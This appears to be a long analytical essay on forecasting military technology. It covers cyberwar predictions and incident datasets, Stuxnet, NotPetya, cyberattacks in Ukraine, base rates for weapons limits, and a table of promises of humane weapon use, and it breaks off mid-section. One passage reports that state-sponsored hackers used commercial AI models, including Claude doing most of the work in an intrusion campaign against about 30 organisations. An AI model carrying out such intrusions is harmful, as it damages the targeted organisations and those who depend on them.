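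John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt used "cyberwar" in "Cyberwar Is Coming!" to mean any fighting organised around information, which included jamming, better sensors and looser chains of command as well as hacking. Their main inspiration was the Mongol cavalry. They admitted that the concept was too speculative to define precisely, so their prediction would fail the clairvoyance test. They were right that information would matter more in battle, but in Ukraine, where drones let both armies watch much of the front, the loss of life has been enormous.

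"Cyberwar Is Coming!" (1993) predicted "netwar" as well as cyberwar. In netwar, governments and other groups would try to change what a population believes, partly by breaking into computer networks. This less famous prediction has held up better. Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails in 2016 fits it closely.

Later warnings were more specific about the damage. In October 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", an attack on targets such as the power grid that would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'*. *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traces the phrase through 25 years of American debate. Officials were its main source, and they often gave no evidence and were vague about who would attack. The warnings usually had no deadline, so a year without such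 an attack could not prove them wrong. However, Panetta was arguing for better defences, and a warning can look mistaken because it led people to prepare.

The political scientist Thomas Rid took the opposite view in a 2012 article. He argued that an act of war must be violent, political and a means to an end, and that no known cyberattack was all three. Rid's book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* divides the real threat into espionage, sabotage and subversion. In *More Attacks Less Violence* (2013), he added that code carries no explosive charge, so it can destroy things only by misusing energy already in the machine it attacks.

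This dispute is partly about the definition of war. Stone, in *Cyber War Will Take Place*, questioned whether force has to be lethal to count as war. Rid and Stone could agree about every blackout and broken machine and still disagree about whether a cyber war had happened. A forecaster would do better to ask about deaths or hours without electricity.

### What the incident data show

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness tried to replace this argument with a count of cyber incidents. Their 2018 paper, *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, describes their rules. They count only incidents between rival states, meaning pairs with a recent history of hostility. A government must have carried out or approved the operation, and at least two verifiable sources must support the attribution. They wait at least a year before recording an incident, and other coders check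 their work.

An early version of the list included 95 attacks from 2001 to 2011, involving 20 of 124 pairs of rivals, according to the security blog Shostack + Friends (2012). The severity scale ran from five, for minimal damage, to one, for an attack that killed someone. The worst cases, the sabotage program Stuxnet and the spying program Flame, scored three.

The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a later version with 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Espionage made up 61% of them, simple disruption 28%, and more serious attempts to degrade the target's systems 10.7%. The new severity scale is reversed, rising from one for probing a network to ten for mass death. A few incidents scored five or six, and none scored higher.

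That gives 21 calendar years without an incident above six. Laplace's rule puts the chance of one in the next year at (0 + 1) / (21 + 2), or about 4%. Under the same assumptions, after *n* years without such an incident, the chance of at least one in the next *m* years is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

For the next ten years, the probability is 10 / 32, or about 31%. The data are therefore a good reason to doubt that a catastrophe is imminent, but they don't justify ruling one out within a decade.

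Cyber operations have rarely forced a concession. In a dataset of 433 incidents, 2.8% led to one, compared with 4.5% of the 266 incidents in the previous version. Both figures work out to about 12 incidents, so the rate fell because the dataset grew while the number of concessions stayed about the same. Most of the incidents were espionage, which usually involves no demand. If none of the 12 concessions followed espionage, the rate for the remaining incidents was about 7%.

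The incidents also rarely led to wider disputes. Duck of Minerva's *Cyber Spillover* reported that only three of 110 incidents between 2001 and 2011 were connected to further international tensions.

### Stuxnet: a narrow aim and a wide spread

The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet to break centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Planning began in 2006, after the Bush administration concluded that a military strike would have "uncertain results", according to TIME's *Obama, Israel Behind Stuxnet Worm and Accelerated Iran Cyberattacks*. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges for short periods, weeks apart, and switched off the operators' warnings.

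Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought Stuxnet was a reasonable but not certain explanation. Even without Stuxnet, up to 10% of these centrifuges broke each year, which would be roughly 870 at the peak. The plant's output of enriched uranium also rose during those months.

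American officials estimated that the attack delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, according to WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012). ProPublica noted that other experts thought enrichment had quickly recovered.

By the end of September 2010 Stuxnet had infected more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran, according to figures from the security company Symantec in MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011). When President Obama learned that it had escaped the plant, he asked whether it could damage other computers. Officials assured him that it could not, and he let the operation continue. They seem to have been right, because Stuxnet was written to attack only a particular combination of industrial equipment. Its spread did little physical harm elsewhere, but it exposed the operation.

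Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyber weapons are harder to build than people think and slightly favour strong states over weak ones. The ease of copying software is therefore a less reliable sign that these weapons will spread quickly, because a state that copies the code still needs detailed knowledge of its own target.

### NotPetya: one country as the target

In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. It posed as ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It was not restricted to specific targets, and after striking Ukrainian banks, ministries and hospitals, it reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drugmaker Merck and Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

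The White House later estimated NotPetya's worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The figure is rough, but few people dispute its scale. *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*, by Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn, calls NotPetya one of the most damaging cyber operations on record.

A forecaster who in 2012 took Stuxnet as the upper limit on the damage a cyber weapon could do would have been badly surprised by NotPetya in 2017. Both programs spread far beyond their targets, but Stuxnet did little harm to the other computers it infected, while NotPetya made their data unrecoverable. NotPetya spread partly through a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, which shows that a state can lose control of a cyber weapon before using it in an attack.

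### Cyber operations in the Russia–Ukraine war

Many analysts expected cyberattacks to do great damage at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. The attack also cut remote access to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. In December 2023 another attack cut service for days at Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million subscribers.

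Yet Ukraine's government and army kept working, and missiles, shells and drones did nearly all the physical damage. Valeriano and Maness cite an earlier study by Kostyuk and Zhukov, who examined 1,841 cyber events in Ukraine from 2013 to 2016 and found no discernible effect on the fighting. A forecaster who started from that result in early 2022 would have done better than one who expected cyberattacks to cripple the country.

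CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, recorded a worldwide spike in disruptive attacks in 2022 and a return to earlier levels in 2023. Ukraine may be an unusually hard target, though. It had years of practice against Russian hackers, and companies such as Microsoft helped defend it.

### The UN norms

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the UN on eleven voluntary norms for states' conduct online. Under one of them, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

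On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on states to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. A year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over operations that included the two grid attacks and NotPetya. Russia denied involvement.

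The wording of the norm leaves room for argument, because the law of war sometimes allows attacks on power stations that supply an army. The norm also covers damage but not preparation, so hackers who only wait inside a network arguably haven't broken it, even if they are preparing to. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into energy, water, transport and communications networks, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies believed that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis, which China denied.

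Attacks on energy systems have continued. In December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant in Poland, though no one lost electricity.

A narrower pledge may have worked somewhat better. In September 2015 Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that their governments would stop stealing each other's intellectual property. Valeriano and Maness cite a report by the security company FireEye that Chinese spying fell sharply afterwards. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, before the agreement, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

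### Is it a bloodless alternative to bombing?

People who call cyber tools humane usually argue that code can break a machine without killing the people around it. Stuxnet is the best example. It has caused no known deaths, while bombing Natanz would probably have killed some of the staff. Albright and colleagues saw the appeal but worried that hostile states would feel justified in responding with cyberattacks of their own, perhaps using a modified Stuxnet to shut down power grids.

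Stuxnet saved lives only if someone would otherwise have bombed the plant at Natanz. It may have delayed such an attack, but Israel and the United States bombed the plant in June 2025. A delay of 15 years would be valuable if Stuxnet caused it, but diplomacy and fear of a wider war presumably contributed too.

In Ukraine, Russia has used cyber tools alongside bombs. Ukraine's security service said in January 2024 that Russian hackers had taken over two surveillance cameras in Kyiv to observe air defences and targets during a missile attack. Such an operation is harmless by itself but may help a missile kill people, much as mustard gas helped shells kill people.

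Indirect deaths are also easy to miss. NotPetya disrupted hospitals, including some in Pennsylvania, and a delayed surgery or blood test can kill a patient without anyone blaming a hacker. In June 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a criminal cyberattack on a laboratory company a year earlier had contributed to a patient's death. Other such deaths may well have gone untraced, but cyber operations have almost certainly killed far fewer people than any sizeable bombing campaign.

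### Counting what states hide

Research teams get very different totals for cyber incidents. Valeriano and Maness's team counts operations between rival states. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024) covers a wider range of politically important incidents, and Harry and colleagues include ordinary crime.

| What the researchers counted | Period | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Operations between rival states, early version | 2001–2011 | 95 |
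| Operations between rival states, version 2.0 | 2000–2020 | 433 |
| Politically or security-relevant incidents worldwide | 2000–May 2024 | 2,889 |
| Any attack with a known victim and a visible effect | 2014–2025 | 16,382 |

The first two counts deliberately leave out a lot. A reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF (2016) objected that studying pairs of rival states misses much of what private groups do, though these groups often matter more than states in cyber conflict. The largest count includes too much for a military forecast, since criminals account for 74.5% of its events.

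Counts also depend on which sources researchers search. When Harry and colleagues added a news-monitoring system that covers more than 65 languages, the American share of recorded events fell from 48.8% to 36.9%. They attribute the drop to better coverage of other countries rather than to a change in who was attacked.

Washington Monthly's *What's the Real Cybersecurity Risk* (2013) warned that data from media reports were very likely biased because they leave out operations that stay secret. Valeriano and Maness answer that enough hidden operations eventually come to light to make the sample representative, and that a state can't coerce an enemy who never notices the attack. The second point is a good one for questions about coercion, but the first is too optimistic because operations don't come to light at random. For example, the public knows about Stuxnet because it spread too far and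 officials later talked to a reporter.

A made-up example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose a state carries out 200 operations and half of them succeed. If 40% of the failures become public but only 10% of the successes do, outsiders will see 40 failures and 10 successes, and will estimate a success rate of 20% instead of 50%. No one knows the true disclosure rates, so a forecaster can't simply correct for them, but can test whether the forecast changes across several plausible values.

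The bias matters less for the worst attacks because they are harder to hide. A government can keep the theft of a file secret for years, but the public would notice a week without electricity, even if the government blamed an accident. The absence of any incident above six is therefore much more reliable evidence than the low rate of concessions, and both are more reliable than any estimate of how often states spy.

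### Will military AI be as hard to observe?

Outsiders can usually see an air strike but not what part software played in it, so known cases of AI targeting, like those of cyber tools, will come partly from leaks and inquiries into mistakes. But armies and their suppliers also like to advertise AI, whereas states seldom boast about hacking. People relying on the public record could therefore overestimate how widely armies use AI and still not learn of its part in particular deaths.

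States' use of AI in hacking is an early test of forecasts about military AI. Google reported in 2025 that groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were using its Gemini model for tasks such as researching targets and writing deceptive messages. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI model Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions, and reported that a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

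Both companies could see this activity because the hackers were using their services. When a state runs a model on its own computers, no supplier can see how it is used. Victims may also be unable to tell whether AI was involved, since a stolen password looks much the same whether a person or a program used it. As of early 2026, Harry and colleagues were still planning to explore ways of identifying AI-enabled attacks in their database. For now, anyone forecasting how many states will use AI in cyber operations by 2030 is mostly forecasting how many will be caught by a company willing to publish its findings.

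## Estimating how often limits on weapons hold

Gas, mines, drones and cyber tools are too few cases to show how often limits on weapons hold. In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth compiled a longer list of attempts to control weapons, from ancient Hindu law to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They call an attempt successful if it restrained what states built, deployed or used, even if a few states broke the rules.

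The list has 44 entries. No one knows whether armies obeyed three of them: the ancient Indian bans on concealed weapons, fire-tipped weapons, and poisoned or barbed arrows. Scharre and Lamberth describe the other 41 outcomes in words and give no totals. The tally below is therefore new, and another reader might classify a few entries differently.

| Outcome | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly or generally successful | 25 | Blinding lasers, biological weapons, weapons in Antarctica |
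| Temporary | 6 | Size of navies between the world wars, intermediate-range missiles |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, submarine attacks on merchant ships |
| Partial or ambiguous | 4 | Explosive bullets, incendiary weapons |

Limits on weapons held in 25 of 41 cases, a raw base rate of 61%. Laplace's rule gives (25 + 1) / (41 + 2), or 60%.

Limits on the same weapon can fail in one country and last in another. In 1523 Henry VIII of England restricted guns to people with an income of at least £100 a year, but he dropped the rule twenty years later when he went to war with France. Japan's rulers moved all gunsmiths to one city in 1607 and then ordered hardly any guns, and the country used almost none for 250 years. As with the mine ban, the limit lasted where no one felt threatened, since Japan had no serious foreign enemy in that time.

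### How the choice of class changes the estimate

A treaty on autonomous weapons would have little in common with many of the 41 attempts, such as the ban on military bases on the moon. Narrower classes give very different estimates:

| Class | Clear successes | Estimate by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts with a known outcome | 25 of 41 | 60% |
| Bans on any use of a weapon in war | 8 of 12 | 64% |
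| Bans made before or soon after first use | 2 of 5 | 43% |
| Rules that kept a weapon in service but limited its wartime use or targets | 0 of 4 | 17% |

The five early bans, all among the twelve bans on use, covered explosive bullets, expanding bullets, gas shells, bombs dropped from balloons, and blinding lasers. The four rules in the bottom row covered submarine attacks on merchant ships, air attacks on undefended cities, landmines under the 1980 protocol, and incendiary weapons. The rule on cities belongs with the other three because it left bombers in service and restricted only what they could attack, though Scharre and Lamberth list it as a ban on use.

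The gap between 64% and 17% is suggestive, but it could be luck. The four limits in the bottom row and the twelve bans on use make 16 limits, of which eight clearly succeeded, none of them in the bottom row. There are 1,820 ways to pick four limits out of 16, and 70 of them include only limits that did not clearly succeed. If the kind of rule made no difference, a result this lopsided would therefore turn up about 4% of the time. This isn't an independent test, because Scharre and Lamberth noticed the pattern in these same cases. The 17% is also very uncertain, since four rules in a row would fail one time in sixteen even if such rules held half the time.

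### Rules about targets: submarines and bombers

In 1899 Russia proposed a ban on submarines, and the other delegates at The Hague turned it down. Many of them thought submarines would only be useful for defending coasts. States left submarines under the general law of the sea. A warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to warn a merchant ship first and could sink it only after getting the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for a captured crew.

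German submarines mostly obeyed these rules at the start of the First World War. Britain had armed its merchant ships and assured the United States that they would never fire first, but told their captains to fire on any submarine that was clearly chasing them. In February 1915, after Britain had in effect blockaded Germany, the Germans announced that they would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. That May a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests led Germany to hold back for periods, but it abandoned the rules altogether in January 1917.

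States wrote the same rules into treaties in 1930 and 1936 but did not solve the problem that had made submarine crews break them. By 1939, even an unarmed merchant ship could radio a submarine's position to the nearest warship. On the day Britain declared war that year, Hitler ordered his submarines to comply, but he began loosening the order within weeks. The United States did not try to comply. Its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

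The rule on bombing cities failed for a different reason. The Hague conference of 1907 prohibited attacks on "undefended" towns, and when Germany bombed Warsaw in September 1939, it argued that Warsaw had defences. Germany was more careful with Britain, which could hit back. Hitler limited the bombing to military targets and reserved the decision on any "terror attacks" for himself. On the night of 24 August 1940, several German crews got lost and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler began the Blitz, and both air forces went on to attack cities deliberately.

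The economist Thomas Schelling explained why the same governments still refrained from using gas. Enemies who can't negotiate can both settle on "no gas", but "some gas" would have required them to agree on how much, where and against whom. The rule on cities was a partial limit, like "some gas", and bombers were so inaccurate at the time that a pilot could break it by accident.

A rule that lets autonomous weapons attack some targets but not others would have the same weakness. If a software error sent a swarm of drones into a town, the enemy could not quickly tell that it was an error.

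Loose definitions also make the estimate harder. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons covers those "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) describes the long argument over whether this wording covers munitions that burn people as a side effect. Armies use white phosphorus mainly to make smoke, so by most readings the protocol doesn't cover it. Israel used it in populated parts of Gaza in 2008 and 2009. Syrian and Russian forces have used undisputed incendiary weapons against civilians in Syria.

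### Early bans: bullets, balloons and lasers

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, such as an ammunition wagon. By 1867 it had a version that would also explode inside a person. Russia then called a conference in St Petersburg, where European states agreed in 1868 not to use explosive projectiles under 400 grams against one another.

Armies have since violated the wording of that agreement many times. Finabel (2026), which works on cooperation between European armies, lists grenades fired from launchers and multipurpose heavy machine gun rounds among the explosive munitions that are now common. However, armies do not commonly use bullets meant to explode inside the body, which the ban was intended to prevent. The ban is recorded in the tally as a partial success. Counting it as a full success would raise the estimate for early bans from 43%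 to (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57%.

Britain made expanding bullets at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, and its delegate at The Hague in 1899 defended them by arguing that colonial enemies kept charging after an ordinary bullet had hit them. The other powers agreed to a ban anyway, partly because they expected it to hurt mainly Britain, which accepted it in 1907. Armies have largely complied. The United States never joined the ban and has used expanding bullets in a few special situations, such as hostage rescue.

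Expanding bullets are useful, so this case is a counterexample to the common view that states give up only useless weapons. Police forces and hunters prefer them because they stop the target more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Still, an army can win a war with ordinary bullets, so it loses little by giving up expanding ones.

The ban on dropping bombs from balloons, also agreed in 1899, was set to last five years. When it came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and no longer wanted it. Britain, which had refused to join the first ban, now supported a second one because it feared that air power would threaten its navy. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911.

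Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons cite the ban on blinding lasers more often than any other example. Sweden and Switzerland began campaigning for it in 1986, when most governments considered such weapons science fiction. The ICRC joined them and compared the weapon to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. In early 1995 two laser weapons that could be used against people's eyes were advertised for sale, which made the danger harder to dismiss. The US Department of Defense cancelled its research, and in October states added a ban to the CCW.

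The ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and no army is known to have fielded one. Armies can still use lasers to find targets, measure distances and dazzle an enemy temporarily. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof therefore considers the ban a poor precedent for autonomous weapons, because armies gave up so little. But the Lieber Institute article concludes from the ban that states can prohibit the unacceptable use of a technology and keep the rest. Both may be right, since states could easily write a ban on autonomous weapons in the same form, but armies would be giving up much more than they did with lasers.

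*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, gives a more encouraging list of early limits that held. Besides blinding lasers, it includes biological weapons, the use of the environment as a weapon, nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space, and bases in Antarctica or on the moon. Adding these six successes to the original five cases raises the count to 8 in 11 and the estimate to 69%. But no army was close to fighting on the moon, and biological weapons were not new in 1972, when the Soviet Union joined the ban while building up a secret programme. If a forecaster instead adds only the failed proposal to ban submarines, the estimate falls to (2 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 38%.

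### Which class fits autonomous weapons

Most current proposals have two parts. According to a Lieber Institute article, negotiators are working toward a ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for the others. The article recommends banning autonomous weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control.

The ban fits the class of early bans, with about a 43% chance of holding, and the rules for everything else fit the class of limits on wartime use, with about a 17% chance. If the treaty counts as holding only when both parts hold, its chance is at most 17%. It would be 43% × 17%, or about 7%, if the two parts held or failed independently, but they probably wouldn't, because a war that broke one would put pressure on the other.

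Even 43% may be too high for the ban. An army could keep a drone that can choose its own targets as long as a person approved each attack, so in practice the ban would restrict how soldiers use a weapon they already have. In that respect, it is closer to the submarine rules than to the ban on blinding lasers.

Such a ban may also no longer count as early. An article for the ICRC (2019) describes David Collingridge's dilemma from 1980, in which people don't know enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it while it is new enough to control easily. Renic, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, suggests that the best time for a ban is when a weapon ready for battle seems imminent. The laser ban fits this, since states agreed to it the year the weapons went on sale. That moment has probably passed for autonomous weapons, because companies already sell drones that can complete an attack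 by themselves.

There is also no treaty yet. The 128 parties to the CCW could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban at a review conference in November 2026, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties settled for a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition. The estimates above apply only if states eventually reach an agreement.

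### Why some limits hold

The oldest explanation, from Morton Royse's 1928 book on aerial bombardment, is that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely states are to restrict it. Later writers mostly agree but add other causes.

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, proposes six criteria:

- **Effectiveness:** a weapon that gives new access to the enemy, or dominance, resists regulation.
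- **Novelty:** the record is mixed, since states tried early on to regulate bombing from the air but refused to ban submarines.
- **Deployment:** a weapon that armies already rely on resists regulation.
- **Medical compatibility:** a weapon whose wounds military hospitals already know how to treat is hard to ban.
- **Disruptiveness:** powerful states try to restrict weapons that threaten their position, though they rarely succeed.
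- **Notoriety:** public disgust and campaigning make a limit more likely.

Several of these criteria count against a limit on autonomous weapons. Armies expect the weapons to be very effective and are starting to deploy them. They also kill with ordinary bullets and explosives, so a surgeon sees nothing unusual in the wounds. Notoriety is the main criterion in favour of a limit, because campaigners have given "killer robots" a bad name.

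Crootof, who looked only at bans, lists eight factors. In Scharre and Lamberth's summary, a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or is inherently indiscriminate, and less likely if the weapon has proved useful or is the only way to do something. It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear, an earlier rule covers the weapon, the public and campaigners support the ban, and enough states join, including the most important ones.

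Scharre and Lamberth reduce these lists to two questions. The first is whether states want the limit, given how useful the weapon is and how horrible it seems. The second is whether they could keep to it, which depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it, whether states can check on each other, and how many of them have to agree. States wanted the rules on submarines, for example, but submarine crews could not follow them safely.

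Whether a limit holds seems to depend much less on its legal status than on whether the enemy complies. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Countries have also shown restraint without a treaty. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after hearing that enemy soldiers were torturing and killing prisoners caught with one.

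Whether a limit holds may also depend on whom it protects. Scharre and Lamberth give a motive for each limit in their historical list. Among those with known outcomes, ten aimed only to prevent unnecessary suffering, mostly that of soldiers, and eight of them succeeded. Another eight aimed only to reduce civilian casualties, and two succeeded, the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Laplace's rule puts the chance of success at 75% for the first group and 30% for the second. One possible reason is that an army that gives up a cruel weapon also benefits, because its own soldiers don't have to face it.

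The campaign against autonomous weapons is largely about protecting civilians, which would favour the lower figure. But all four failed or mixed rules about targets also aimed to protect civilians, so the 30% and 17% figures are mostly based on the same evidence, counted differently.

Clear, complete bans have a better record than complicated rules, but it is hard to tell whether their clarity and completeness are the cause, because states may agree to such bans mainly for weapons they can do without. The naval powers that valued submarines would not accept a complete ban on them, so no one knows whether one would have held. A clear, complete ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not necessarily have a 64% chance of holding if armies want those weapons.

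### Testing the count

The 60% for all attempts depends on Scharre and Lamberth's choice to list only weapons that someone tried to limit. They stress that most of the time states compete without any limits. If states agreed to limit one new weapon in four, and 60% of those limits held, only 15% of new weapons would be under a limit that worked.

Failed negotiations are also easy to miss. The list includes the proposals to ban submarines, but not the 1923 draft rules on air warfare, the 1932 talks on the size of armies, or the Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons. It also includes three cases of restraint without an agreement, on saw-backed bayonets, anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, and all three count as successes. Informal restraint that breaks down after a month leaves little trace, so the informal cases on a list like this will nearly always be successes.

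Four more successes concern places where hardly anyone wanted to put weapons at the time: Antarctica, the moon, the seabed and, for weapons of mass destruction, outer space. The treaties may have prevented a future arms race, but they didn't require any army to give up anything it was using.

Some of the successes have also weakened since 2022. Scharre and Lamberth count fifty years of American and Russian limits on nuclear arsenals, ending with the New START treaty, as a single success. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty's only permitted extension expired on 5 February 2026. That entry now belongs with the temporary limits. Five states have left the Mine Ban Treaty and Lithuania has left the ban on cluster munitions, so a strict coder might downgrade those two entries to partial successes.

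| Change to the list | Clear successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 41 | 60% |
| Add the three failed negotiations | 25 of 44 | 57% |
| Remove the three cases of informal restraint | 22 of 38 | 58% |
| Remove the four remote places | 21 of 37 | 56% |
| Count New START as temporary | 24 of 41 | 58% |
| Also count the mine and cluster bans as partial | 22 of 41 | 53% |
| All of the above | 15 of 37 | 41% |

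Each change alone has little effect on the estimate, but together they lower it by about a third. The lower estimate would still be more than twice the 17% for rules about wartime use, so the choice of reference class matters more than any one entry.

The estimate also depends on the definition of success, and 60% is the wrong number for a question about perfect compliance. The third model question was whether a treaty would be in force in 2035 with no UN finding that a party had broken it. Nine of the 25 successes come with a qualification, such as "with some exceptions" or "largely successful". If those nine don't count as successes, the count is 16 in 41, and the estimate is 40% before any of the other changes.

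The cases also depend on one another. Six entries come from two conferences at The Hague and two from the Outer Space Treaty, while four treaties on nuclear-free zones appear once as a group and again under nuclear testing. The rules on submarines and on bombing cities failed in the same two wars. Counting them as one failure raises the estimate for their class only from 17% to 20%, but it leaves just three cases in that class.

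Hindsight is harder to correct for. The list comes from Scharre's doctoral thesis, and Scharre already knew how each case had turned out when judging whether, for example, the ban on explosive bullets had survived "in spirit". Asking several people to code the outcomes separately would show how much they disagree, but they too would already know, for example, that gas was used at Ypres.

### Can a failed rule lead to a better one?

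Defenders of early regulation object to counting limits as simple successes or failures. They argue that law builds on earlier law, so a rule should also get credit for its influence on later law. The ban on explosive bullets helped delegates justify the ban on expanding ones thirty years later. The draft rules on air warfare of 1923 never came into force, but a Tokyo court relied on them in 1963 when it ruled on the atomic bombings, and in 1977 states agreed on binding rules for air attacks on land targets.

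The historical list gives this argument some support. The six failures concern five weapons: crossbows, gas, bombers, submarines and mines. Gas and mines later came under treaties that count as successes. It is less clear that the failed rules led to the later ones. The horrors of the First World War might have led countries to agree to the Geneva Protocol on gas even without the 1899 agreement.

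States also waited a long time for the replacements: 17 years for a better treaty on mines, 26 for one on gas, and 70 for binding rules on bombing, during which air raids killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. If a weak agreement on autonomous weapons came into force in 2028 and failed at once, even the shortest of these delays would put its replacement in 2045. A forecaster can ignore that possibility for a question that closes in 2035, but for one about the middle of the century, the chance of a replacement could raise the estimate considerably.

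## Estimating how often promises of humane use are kept

A forecaster who wants a base rate for how often promises of humane use are kept has to build a list of those promises first. Unlike treaties, which have a text and a list of members, most of these promises appear only in a letter, a speech or a sales pitch, and no one keeps a register of them.

### Which promises count

The list below includes promises that pass five tests. First, an inventor, expert, official or government made the promise about a particular weapon or kind of attack. Second, the promise either presented the weapon as a way to reduce death or suffering, or committed a force to limits on its use. Third, the promise was specific enough that it could be broken. Fourth, armed forces later used the weapon or had a real chance to. Fifth, someone other than the promise's author left evidence of what happened. The list leaves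 out treaties, which are already in the count of limits.

Many promises have to be excluded because they aren't specific enough to fail. Democracy Now! (2021) quotes Obama promising that American forces would do "everything in our power to avoid civilian casualties" in the war against Islamic State. Even someone who knew everything that happened in the war couldn't settle whether that promise was kept. Obama also called the campaign "the most precise air campaign in history", which people can at least check.

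Broken promises are easier to find than kept ones because reporters and historians write about them more. One way to correct for this is to look for weapons that dropped out of the news after someone renounced them, and most of the kept pledges below came from that search. The outcomes are rough judgements, and those marked "partly" or "unclear" don't count as kept.

| Who and when | Kind | What would count as keeping it | Outcome |
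|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Gatling, 1877 | Claim | Rapid-firing guns lead to smaller armies and fewer deaths | Not kept |
| Military surgeons, about 1890 | Claim | Jacketed rifle bullets cause milder wounds than lead ones | Kept |
| J. B. S. Haldane, 1925 | Claim | Mustard gas makes war less deadly | Not kept |
| US bomber advocates, 1940 | Claim | Most bombs hit the factory and not the town | Not kept |
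| Robert McNamara, 1966 | Claim | Sensors in Laos let the United States bomb less | Not kept |
| Pentagon, by 2002 | Claim | Only 0.01% of smart mines fail to destroy themselves | Not kept |
| US officials, 1991 | Claim | Guided bombs spare civilians near targets in cities | Partly |
| Barack Obama, 2013 | Claim | Drones kill fewer civilians than crewed aircraft | Unclear |
| Obama, on the war against Islamic State | Claim | Air strikes rarely kill civilians | Not kept |
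| Germany, 1916 | Pledge | Submarines warn merchant ships before sinking them | Not kept |
| Britain, 1939 | Pledge | Bombers attack only military targets | Not kept |
| US Army Air Corps, 1940 | Pledge | Bombers attack only military targets | Not kept |
| Franklin Roosevelt, 1943 | Pledge | The United States does not use gas first in the war | Kept |
| China, 1964 | Pledge | China does not use nuclear weapons first | Kept |
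| Richard Nixon, 1969 | Pledge | The United States does not use biological weapons | Kept |
| Gerald Ford, 1975 | Pledge | The United States does not use herbicides first in war, except around its bases | Kept |
| Obama, 2013 | Pledge | No drone strike without near certainty that civilians are safe | Partly |
| States at the UN, 2015 | Pledge | No cyberattacks that unlawfully damage critical infrastructure | Not kept |
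| Netherlands, by 2015 | Pledge | No air strike that planners expect to kill civilians | Partly |
| Joe Biden, 2022 | Pledge | No use or transfer of antipersonnel mines except for Korea | Not kept |

Germany made its 1916 pledge to the United States after a German submarine torpedoed the ferry *Sussex*, and kept it for about nine months. Britain made its 1939 pledge in reply to an appeal from Roosevelt, on the condition that its enemies observe the same limits, so it could argue that Germany had released it from the pledge by bombing Warsaw.

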